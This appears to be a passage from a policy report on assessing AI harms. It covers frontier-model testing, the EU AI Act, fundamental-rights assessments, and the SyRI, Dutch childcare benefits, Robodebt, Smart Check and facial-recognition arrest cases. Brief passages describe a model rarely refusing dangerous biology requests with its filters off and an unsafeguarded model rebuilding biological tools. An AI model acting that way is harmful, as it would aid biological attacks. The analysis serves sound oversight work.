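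Some of the harm would also be irreversible. A welfare office that wrongly stops a payment can restore it, although the family may have suffered in the meantime. Nobody can undo deaths in an epidemic or reliably take back a model's weights once other people have copied them. In the formula for everyday systems, the share of failures that somebody corrects in time would be close to zero. Regulators often learn from early accidents, which is a bad way to learn about a harm that might be enormous the first time it happens.

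A regulator with a small staff can also closely follow the few companies that develop frontier models. Koessler and colleagues argue that the risks to public safety could largely stem from a small number of decisions by these companies, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. By contrast, thousands of employers and public offices might use a biased scoring tool, and each would decide for itself how to use it.

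Finally, a developer can test a model before anyone else has it. Kierans and colleagues write that a model's underlying abilities can create risks whatever its intended use, and even before deployment, for instance if somebody steals it. OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how early testing can work. OpenAI's most serious level of cyber capability, "Critical", covers models that can attack hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating. It then strengthened the safeguards, and AISI's later results support that rating for both Astra models.

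Outside testers can also find problems while there is still time to fix them. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its separate biology filters off, rarely refused dangerous requests in one test. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. But that time can be short. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI released it on 17 November, so a regulator that found something alarming in such a test would have had four days to act on it.

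However, nobody knows exactly where the floor is until a model has crossed it. A model that fails a test may still have the capability, because the testers may have stopped too soon. In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. Testers therefore have to try hard to bring out a model's best performance, and a developer would be wise to add safeguards some way below the estimated floor.

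### Dangerous ability in a single field

The abilities that matter for a particular harm may have little to do with a model's general capability. ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins, cannot write an essay or a computer program, so it would do very badly on a general test of AI capability. But given part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, it can fill in the rest, and it is among the most advanced models at that task. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, has open weights. The two larger ones run on the developer's servers, behind safety filters.

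In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven stages, from intention to release, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call this judgement subjective, and researchers disagree about it. Some of those they cite think current biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk, while others expect AI tools to help attackers significantly.

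Much of the disagreement concerns the stages that a model doesn't affect. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each of the seven stages. The chance of completing them all is about 0.8%. If a tool raises four of those chances to 75%, the total rises about fivefold, to 4%. But if the attacker has almost no chance at one of the remaining three stages, the total stays close to zero however much the tool helps with the other four. A useful estimate of the risk from ESM3 therefore needs evidence about every stage, including those that don't involve AI.

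The EU AI Act's extra duties for the most advanced models would require ESM3's developer to assess and reduce such risks, but Qureshi and colleagues conclude that these duties do not apply to ESM3, for two reasons. ESM3 falls below the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, and it appears not to be a general-purpose model, the only kind the threshold covers. The European Commission's guidelines describe a general-purpose model as one that took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The Commission can extend the duties to models below the threshold, and the Act's criteria for doing so even mention biological sequences, but only general-purpose models are eligible.

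The downloadable version may be even further from the EU threshold than Qureshi and colleagues suggest. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, training its 1.4 billion parameters on 771 billion tokens would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, so the published figure is probably for the largest version. If so, the version anyone can run is more than a thousand times below the threshold.

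Lowering the general threshold far enough to include it would also bring in very many harmless models. A separate test for biological ability would be more precise, but it would also have to cover general-purpose models, because the line between them and biological tools is fading. Some developers of biological tools publish only part of their methods to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that this protection may fail if a general-purpose model can rebuild a tool from the published part. In SecureBio's tests, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards reproduced published biological tools well, and some of its copies outperformed the originals' published baselines.

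### When more capability prevents harm

In all the cases so far, harm follows when a model succeeds at its task. Most harm in medicine and driving comes from system failures, so greater ability can make people safer.

In medicine, for example, Microsoft researchers built MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose which tests to order. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents their study, published in *Science* in October 2026, which compared the system with general physicians on simulated cases. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system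 scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

That is 17 wrong diagnoses per hundred hard cases compared with 64, and 20 per hundred emergency cases compared with 53. The comparison somewhat overstates the system's advantage, because hospitals would normally send the hardest cases to specialists or to a team, as 박 notes. Simulated patients also don't leave out symptoms or refuse tests the way real ones do. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which should give a better idea of how many errors the system would prevent in practice.

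The driverless-car company Waymo compared its cars with human drivers in similar conditions, over more than 270 million driverless miles on real roads up to June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone, as *Fortune* reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Injury crashes are only one measure of safety, however. In November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways after several of them drove into a construction closure, although Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

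Both companies compared a machine with people, so neither result directly shows that a stronger AI system causes less harm than a weaker one, but that is easy to infer. A car that detects fewer pedestrians will hit more of them, and a diagnostic system that is wrong more often will send more patients for the wrong treatment, unless people rely on the stronger system so much more that the extra use cancels out the gain.

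A single upgrade can therefore lower some risks, raise others and leave others about the same. Suppose a developer replaces a general-purpose model with a much stronger one. A hospital that uses it for diagnosis makes fewer mistakes. An intruder who gets past the model's safeguards may be able to take over that hospital's network. Someone who wants to make fake nude pictures gains almost nothing, because much weaker software can already make them. So a regulator has to decide which harm it is trying to prevent before it can learn much from a capability score.

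## How an effect on fundamental rights is assessed

When a fundamental right might be harmed, lawyers first ask whether a measure limits that right, rather than starting with the technology. If the measure does, they ask whether the limit can be justified. Most rights allow some limits. For example, a tax office may look at people's bank records if it has a good enough reason and follows certain rules.

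For the rights in the EU Charter, Article 52(1) contains those rules. A court asks roughly the following questions:

1. Does the measure limit a protected right?
2. Does the limit have a basis in law that is clear enough for people to foresee how it will affect them?
3. Does it respect the essence of the right, or does it leave the right with no real content?
4. Does it serve an aim of general interest, or protect the rights of others?
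5. Is it necessary, or would a less intrusive measure work as well?
6. Is it proportionate, meaning that the aim is important enough to justify the burden on the people affected?

If the answer to the first question is no, the inquiry ends. Otherwise the measure must pass all the other tests. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no limits.

EU legislators answered the same questions in 2026, when they banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban limits freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) justify these limits on the grounds that the ban protects other people's rights, covers only realistic images of identifiable people, and excludes images made with consent.

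None of the six questions is about how advanced a model is, but capability can affect some of the answers. A more capable model can be easier to justify in one respect and harder in another. A fraud detector that is wrong most of the time may catch too little fraud to justify the intrusion, while a model that can infer people's illnesses from their shopping is more intrusive than one that can't.

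### The SyRI judgment

In 2020 the Dutch government lost a case about a system that it described as simple. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) concerns Systeem Risico Indicatie, or SyRI, which the government used to look for benefit and tax fraud. (The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a different system.)

Public bodies such as municipalities and the tax administration asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run a SyRI project, typically on one neighbourhood. An agency then combined their records, replaced names with codes, and compared the records with a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs. One example from the legislative history was a person with several lock-up garages who had registered a number of vehicles in a short time. If the points reached a cut-off,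 the agency restored the person's name and passed the file to government analysts, who decided whether the person was worth investigating. If so, the minister issued a risk report, which could stay on a register for two years.

The records could come from 17 categories, including tax, debts, housing, education and pensions. The court found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that would not qualify.

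The government said SyRI compared existing facts using a "simple decision tree" and was not a deep-learning or self-learning system. But it refused to disclose the risk model, the warning signs or the data used in particular projects, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore could not check this description. It assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the law allowed it.

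The court applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and involves a test much like the Charter's.

| Question | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Does SyRI limit the right to private life? | Yes, and both sides agreed |
| Is its basis in law clear enough? | Left open |
| Does it have a legitimate aim? | Yes, preventing and combating fraud |
| Is there a pressing social need? | Yes, since welfare fraud alone came to between €500 million and €1 billion |
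| Does the law strike a fair balance between that aim and private life? | No |

Secrecy was the main reason for the last answer. Nobody outside the government could check how the decision tree worked. The law did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report about them existed, so it was hard to see how they could defend themselves. A report could not be the only basis for a penalty, but the court held that it still significantly affected a person's private life.

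Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The court saw a risk that the system would link fraud to low income or an immigrant background, though it did not find that this had happened. Analysts reviewed each case, but this was not enough of a safeguard because the way they made their final selection was also secret. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports that Philip Alston, the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, had warned the court in a brief that SyRI threatened the rights of the poorest in particular.

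The court also objected to how the government approved projects. Each public body judged whether its own data was necessary, but no independent body reviewed the whole combination of data in advance. The government had not carried out a data protection assessment for each project either, although the court knew of only five projects since the law took effect.

The court declared that the parts of the law that covered SyRI had no binding effect. But it refused to order the government to publish its risk models or destroy the data it had collected, and it did not decide whether SyRI broke specific data protection rules.

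SyRI's effectiveness played almost no part in the court's decision. The claimants argued that its projects had produced no results, but the court said a government doesn't have to prove in advance that a tool works to show a pressing need. The court also said that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves. In earlier cases, Dutch judges had accepted the linking of records when the data was limited and objective criteria justified the profile. Making the model more accurate would therefore not have changed the ruling, but open criteria, less data and an independent check might have, even with a cruder model.

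### The assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act

The court ruled in the SyRI case about six years after the law on SyRI took effect. Article 27 of the AI Act is meant to make some organisations think about rights before they first use a high-risk system, but for many such systems its duties will not apply until December 2027.

The European Commission's *Article 27* applies the duty to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. These public services can include education, healthcare and housing, according to the European Commission's *Recital 96*. High-risk systems in critical infrastructure are exempt.

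The table lists the required contents, with invented answers for a welfare office that uses a score to choose which claims to review.

| What the assessment must describe | Example |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | The score selects claims, and a caseworker decides |
| How long and how often the deployer will use it | Monthly, for two years |
| Who is likely to be affected | All claimants, including people who read the local language poorly |
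| The specific risks of harm to them | Payments stop by mistake, or some groups face many more checks |
| Human oversight | A caseworker reads the whole file before stopping a payment |
| What happens if the harm occurs | The office restores the payment within a week and handles complaints |

The assessment covers a system's capability only indirectly. When the office describes the risks of harm, it must consider information from the system's provider, which can include the system's accuracy. The office must then send the results to a market surveillance authority and update the assessment if the facts change.

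Most private companies, including an ordinary firm that uses AI to rank job applicants, are exempt from the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights. The European Parliament wanted the duty to cover every deployer of a high-risk system, but negotiations with member states narrowed it mainly to public bodies (Gill-Pedro, 2025, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*).

Article 27 also doesn't require the deployer to address much of what a court would ask, such as whether the system is necessary, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the benefits justify the burden. The deployer doesn't have to consult the people affected, which disability campaigners have criticised, and it can start using the system without the authority's approval. An office could therefore fill in every row of the table for a tool that a court would later find unlawful.

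Gill-Pedro argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum. On this reading, public authorities can still carry out a more demanding assessment and decide against using a system, and the company selling it cannot challenge that decision under EU market rules. This gives careful authorities considerable power but does little to constrain careless ones.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reports that many people who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas don't know how to assess risks to rights systematically. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out key elements for a model template. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, published by the civil-society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, describes a five-phase method. The Act also requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire.

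A 2026 amendment lets deployers cite or copy relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment. This saves work, but *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, warns that deployers could use it as a shortcut and assess only data protection. They could then miss other harms, such as a hiring tool that handles personal data lawfully but rejects qualified women.

### HUDERIA

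The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a broader method called HUDERIA, which public bodies and companies can use voluntarily. The Council's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes four parts: an analysis of the system's context, consultation with the people affected, a detailed assessment of impacts, and a plan to reduce them.

HUDERIA divides the severity of an impact into three variables and treats probability separately:

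- **Scale** is how serious the harm is.
- **Scope** is how many people it affects and for how long.
- **Reversibility** is how far those people can get back to where they were before.
- **Probability** is how likely the harm is to occur.

Assessors consider these variables for each harm and each affected group, because the same mistake can hurt some people more than others. If a welfare office stops a payment for a month, a claimant with savings may recover completely, while one without savings may lose their home.

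HUDERIA also begins with questions that Article 27 leaves out. Assessors ask whether existing methods would handle the problem better than AI, and whether the system's benefits outweigh its risks. Separately, they ask whether its use is incompatible with respect for human rights. If the system fails on either ground, the organisation should not build or use it.

Users can choose whether to combine the four variables by calculating a score, placing each harm in a grid, or relying on a written judgement. HUDERIA suggests that they take account of grave harm to a few people as well as slight harm to many, which a simple total could hide.

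### Can anyone score a right?

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and this covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. It is fairly clear what it means for one injury to be twice as likely as another, but much less clear what it means for one loss of dignity to be twice as severe.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that grading effects on rights by seriousness is compatible with protecting those rights. They read the Act as first weighing the possible harm against the purpose of a system, and then weighing the benefit of regulation against its cost to companies and public bodies. For example, the Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work but exempts medical and safety uses because of their purpose, even though the intrusion may be just as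 deep. Grading also keeps the duties workable, since a regulator that treated every effect on a right as equally serious could not decide which systems to inspect first.

Critics reply that measuring the value of a right contradicts the idea of having one. Suppose a fraud-detection tool saves a million taxpayers €10 each, but wrongly takes €6,000 from each of 500 families without a hearing. The savings come to €10 million and the losses to €3 million, so the tool's benefits exceed its harms in a simple sum. The critics argue that the taxpayers' gains cannot make up for the wrong done to any of those families.

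The Hague court considered the cost of fraud alongside the intrusion into private life, and it could have upheld a better law with the same aim. But it decided the case by asking whether the law contained enough safeguards for the people whose data SyRI might process, not by adding up gains and losses. The law failed even though up to €1 billion of welfare fraud was at stake.

Both sides are partly right, because limiting a right is different from violating it. Public benefits can help to justify a limit, but a limit that fails the legal test is a violation even if it benefits other people. A score can therefore help an authority decide which systems to examine first or how much oversight to require, but it cannot show that a system is lawful.

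Multiplying probability by severity can give a grave but unlikely harm a low score. Gasiola and colleagues favour putting severity first, so that a grave harm could trigger strict duties even when it is unlikely. Somebody would still have to decide which harms are grave.

Another option is to assess the effect without numbers. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that assessors describe specific situations in which people would use a system, identify the legal duties and rights involved, and resolve conflicts through proportionality. Assessors could revise their conclusions when new facts appear. This is closer to how a court reasons, and it gives affected people reasons they can challenge. But it takes legal skill, and Ferrigno and colleagues accept that companies, especially smaller ones, may be unprepared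 to apply broadly worded rights directly.

Gasiola and colleagues also warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose their measurements so that a system falls into a lower risk category. The Act allows a company to argue that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the high-risk list, which creates an opportunity for this. Suppose a fraud tool screens 100,000 people and flags 2,000, of whom 1,000 are innocent. The company can report that the tool wrongly flags 1% of the people it screens, even though half of the people it flags are innocent. The Commission could specify which figure companies must report, but it would still have to judge how serious it is to treat an innocent person as a suspect.

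## Simple systems that make decisions about people

A flag in a fraud database does no harm until somebody acts on it. In a typical welfare office, six steps lie between a person's records and a lost payment. The office collects data, a model turns the data into a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a flag. Then an official acts on the flag, either the office or the claimant has to prove their case, and the claimant may appeal. An error can start at any step, and later steps can correct it or make it much worse.

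### From a record to a penalty

Errors in the data often come from how the office collected it. Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 10,000 claims, 2% of which contain a mistake. If officials check 20% of claims in North and 5% in South, they will find about 40 mistakes in North and 10 in South. If the office counts every unchecked claim as correct, a model trained on these records will learn that claims from North are four times as likely to be wrong. The office will then check North even more closely and find more mistakes there.

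The score measures how closely a claimant resembles people whose claims were wrong in the past. Someone whose file is entirely accurate can therefore get a high score because of an irregular income, a recent move or a shared address, all of which may be innocent. The danger is that officials will treat the resemblance as evidence of what the claimant did.

The cut-off determines how many people come under suspicion. Because fraud is usually rare, even a fairly good test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, which makes 1,000 fraudsters and 99,000 honest people. A test that catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest people gives 800 correct flags and 4,950 false ones. Only 14% of the flags are right. In general:

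share of flags that are right = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × w)

Here b is the base rate (the share of claimants who commit fraud), c is the share of fraud that the test catches, and w is the share of honest claimants it flags. If 20% of claimants committed fraud, 80% of the same test's flags would be right. An office therefore needs to know the base rate, as well as the test's error rates, to tell how far to trust a flag.

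The next table keeps the base rate at 1% and the share of fraud caught at 80%.

| Honest people wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 1% | 800 | 990 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 99 | 89% |

Even a false-flag rate of 1% puts 990 innocent people under suspicion. The office could also reduce false flags by raising the cut-off on its current model, but it would miss more fraud.

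The effect on the 4,950 innocent people in the top row depends on what the official does. A phone call to ask about a missing document takes each of them a few minutes. If the office instead stops their €1,000 monthly payments for two months while it investigates, they go without a total of €9.9 million.

The burden of proof can matter more than the quality of the model. If the office has to prove fraud, most false flags end when a caseworker looks and finds nothing. Suppose it still penalises 2% of the innocent people flagged, which is 99 people. If claimants have to prove their innocence instead, many more will fail because they have lost the papers, don't understand the letter, or don't know what they are supposed to prove. If 30% fail, the office penalises 1,485 innocent people, nearly twice the number of fraudsters it caught. Even with the better test, which flags only 1% of honest people,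 it would penalise 297, three times as many as with the worse test when the office has to prove its case.

An appeal is the last chance to correct the mistake. If a fifth of the 1,485 people appeal and half of those win, about 150 get their money back and more than 1,300 do not. The office may then record those who did not as confirmed fraudsters and train its next model on those records. A poor appeals process therefore also keeps the people who run the model from seeing how often it is wrong.

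### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, nearly all of these steps went wrong at once. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance and used a risk classification model to choose which applications to examine. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including second nationality. Dutch News (2020) reported that the tax authority also admitted it had given 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality.

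Officials then asked the selected parents for more evidence. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that when parents asked which information was wrong or which documents were missing, the authority consistently refused to explain. Parents therefore had to disprove an accusation without knowing what it was.

The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy, concludes that flawed legislation no longer distinguished mistakes from deliberate fraud. Parents were responsible for getting complicated information right, and the authority could demand large repayments for small mistakes. The inquiry also found that recovered money helped to pay for the search for fraud, which created a financial incentive to look for it where none existed.

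Appeals did little to help. The inquiry found that the administrative courts knew how devastating the policy was and ignored it. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld judgments against parents. The head of the Dutch data protection authority accused it of discrimination for doing so, according to Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

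The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), and ordered them to repay thousands of euros each. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*.

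Victims received compensation of €30,000 or more, but deciding who was a victim has been difficult too. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper *NRC*, which relied on internal documents and seven unnamed sources. According to these, the finance ministry compensated at least 20,000 parents who weren't victims, despite warnings from its own officials. If this is right, the mistaken payments total at least €600 million.

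The scale of the harm was due mostly to the law, which led to the ruinous repayments, and to officials, who stayed silent. The model helped decide whom to examine, and did so in a discriminatory way. The inquiry warned that the same harm could happen again because the underlying patterns were still in place. A few months later, the data protection authority said that "very little has changed" in the government's use of algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

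### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did as much damage with hardly any AI at all. Its central calculation was a division that anyone could do on a pocket calculator. (Whether software this simple counts legally as AI is a separate question.)

The Australian government wanted to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed yearly earnings. Its scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads the yearly total evenly over 26 fortnights.

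Suppose a student works full time for half the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight, and claims benefits in the other half, when they earn nothing. Their yearly income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400 a fortnight, applying that average produces an apparent overpayment of A$300 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The student gets a demand for A$3,900 that they don't owe.

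The error was predictable. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging assumes stable earnings all year. This is unlikely for people who don't work standard hours, especially students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year. The method was therefore least accurate for many of the people most likely to claim benefits.

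As in the Dutch case, the people accused bore the burden of proof. To challenge an averaged figure, they had to show what they had earned in each fortnight, sometimes with payslips more than five years old. Those who had thrown the payslips away, or whose employer had closed, might have no way to disprove an incorrect figure.

Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that between July 2015 and November 2019 the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. That is around A$4,300 each. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry, found that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. It heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after they received debt notices.

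Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal struck down the use of income averaging in numerous decisions. Each decision helped the person who had appealed, but the department went on using the method against everyone else. Correct decisions on appeal are not enough unless somebody also applies them to everyone in the same position.

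The government has since cancelled or repaid most of the debts, according to Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. When the commission published its findings in 2023, Australia's prime minister, Albanese, quoted its verdict that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money" in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

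Both of those governments were careless with people's rights, but the city of Amsterdam tried hard to be careful. In 2021 it began developing Smart Check, a model to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. In 2025 MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of the project. The city had given them several versions of the model and data on how it assessed real applicants.

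The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* describes Smart Check as an "explainable boosting machine" that used 15 criteria, none of them officially sensitive. The type of model the city chose calculates a separate contribution for each criterion and adds them up, so staff can see what raised a person's score. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, lists three assessments, including one on data protection and one on human rights.

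Leaving out nationality and sex did not make the model fair, because other facts about people are correlated with them. Early tests showed bias against migrants and men. The developers gave some training cases more weight to correct for this, but when they tried the new version on real applications, it was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead.

The city concluded from its pilot that Smart Check was neither fair nor effective and scrapped it, according to the Pulitzer Center. The register lists September 2023 as the end date. Only people who applied for welfare during the pilot were directly affected, and nothing like the Dutch or Australian compensation schemes followed. In that sense the city's precautions worked, because it tested the model on a small scale, measured the results and stopped.

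Any project like this also faces a mathematical problem. Suppose 1% of applicants in one group commit fraud and 2% in another, and a test catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest people in both. By the formula above, 14% of the flags are right in the first group and 25% in the second, so the same flag is weaker evidence against someone in the first group.

The city could make the flags equally reliable by wrongly flagging only 2.5% of honest people in the group with less fraud. But honest people in the other group would then be twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. It could instead catch a smaller share of the fraud in one group than in the other, but that is also unequal treatment. Unless the model is perfect or fraud is equally common in both groups, somebody has to choose which inequality to accept. A more accurate model makes the differences smaller but doesn't remove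 that choice.

### Searching a database of faces

Police use of facial recognition has the same base-rate problem as fraud detection, but on a much larger scale. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes verification from identification. Verification compares one photo with another, as when a phone checks its owner's face. Police looking for an unknown suspect use identification, which compares one photo with every face in a database.

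Every additional face in the database creates another chance of a false match. If the chance of mistaking two particular strangers for each other is q, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match when a face is compared with N strangers is 1 − (1 − q)^N. The table shows the results when q is one in a million.

| Faces in the database | Average number of false matches | Chance of at least one |
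|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 12 million | 12 | Over 99.99% |

Software that confuses one pair of strangers in a million would be almost perfect for unlocking phones, but it would wrongly match about a dozen innocent people when searching a database of 12 million. To keep the chance of any false match to one in a thousand, it could confuse only about one pair in 12 billion.

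Database size has much less effect on missed matches. In an older NIST study, the rate at which software failed to find a person who was in the database rose by a factor of only about 1.2 when the number of images grew from 160,000 to 1.6 million. A company can therefore truthfully advertise that its software rarely misses anyone, even in a huge database, without telling buyers how often it picks out the wrong person.

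The risk of a false match also depends on how the police set up the search. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (2025), which tested the facial recognition tool for the British police's national database, describes two settings: the number of faces to return and a threshold for how similar a face must be to appear in the list. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) describes police investigations as searches with no threshold, in which the software returns a fixed number of faces, such as the 50 closest, for a human examiner to review. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on that list is innocent, so the false positive rate for such searches is 100% however good the software is.

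In 2024, software from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of people in NIST's tests, with a threshold that let through false matches in one search in a thousand, according to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). Suppose police run 1,000 searches with good photos, and the culprit is in the database in half of them. With that threshold, the software would return about 499 culprits and, on average, fewer than one innocent person. If the police removed the threshold and took the closest face each time, the same software would return about 500 culprits and 500 innocent people.

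The argument for removing the similarity threshold is that crime-scene photos are often poor, so a true match may get a low score and a strict threshold would hide it. Removing the threshold is reasonable if detectives treat the list as people to rule out, but dangerous if they assume the top result is the person in the photo.

### Better scores and wrongful arrests

NIST found that facial recognition error rates in 2018 were about a hundredth of what they had been in 2010, mainly because developers had switched to deep neural networks. With good portrait photos, the best software failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches of 12 million people. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that its software came first in NIST's latest search of 12 million police photos, and that it made over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photos than the company's 2025 version.

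But wrongful arrests have continued. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft after software matched an old photo of him to a security camera image. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a rights organisation, describes the image as grainy and badly lit, with the suspect looking away from the camera. It also quotes a former Detroit police chief saying that the technology alone would misidentify people "96 percent of the time". That was a rough remark, not a test result, but it is compatible with NIST's 0.1% because NIST counted how often the software missed people who were in the database and had good photos, while the chief was talking about how often a real search led to the wrong person.

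By April 2026 the ACLU knew of 14 people whom US police had wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match (Yu and Wessler, *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*). A month earlier, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* had counted at least nine. Ratanpal's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (2026) and Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* give more detail on two of the cases below.

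| Person and date of arrest | What should have raised doubts | What it cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Christopher Gatlin, St. Louis, 2021 | The photo showed a hooded, partly hidden face, and police had no supporting evidence | 17 months in jail |
| Kimberlee Williams, Oklahoma, 2021 | She lived in Oklahoma, and the frauds took place in Maryland | Six months in jail and her job |
| Randal Quran Reid, Georgia, 2022 | Reid lived far from Louisiana, where the crime took place | Nearly a week in jail, with a later settlement of $200,000 |
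| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | She was eight months pregnant, and the suspect on camera was not | 11 hours in detention |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, 2025 | Her bank records put her in Tennessee during a fraud in North Dakota | About six months in jail and her home |

The list of 14 known cases is short compared with how often police use the technology. The Federation of American Scientists reports that New York police alone made 2,878 arrests as a result of facial recognition in their first five years of using it. But we can't calculate an error rate from the list, because a case gets onto it only if somebody finds out that police used the software. Yu and Wessler say that Maryland police hid their use of it from the court when they applied for the warrant against Kimberlee Williams.

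A false match can also bias the evidence that is supposed to check it. After a match, police often show a witness a photo line-up that includes the matched person. The software chose that person because they look like the suspect, so they tend to resemble the suspect more than the others do. If the witness picks them, that choice rests on the same resemblance as the match, even though it seems to be a second piece of evidence. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such line-ups.

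An examiner who reviews a facial recognition match isn't a reliable safeguard. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the software is often better than people at comparing faces, and that its mistakes tend to occur on difficult images. So people are least able to correct the software when it is wrong. A different kind of evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time of the crime, is a much better check.

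The case of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, suggests that a high similarity score may mean little. In 2024 police in Jacksonville Beach obtained a warrant to arrest him on a charge of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the facial recognition software had given a similarity score of 93%, and that the system runs IDEMIA's algorithms. Police may well have been using an older version than the one that now leads NIST's rankings. A similarity of 93% doesn't mean a 93% chance of being the same person, and in a large database several strangers might score as highly.

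ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the detective left the best evidence in Dillon's favor out of the warrant application, including the poor quality of the photo and a search of number-plate records that found no sign of his vehicles in the area. If that is true, the judge who approved the warrant did not have the information needed to catch the error.

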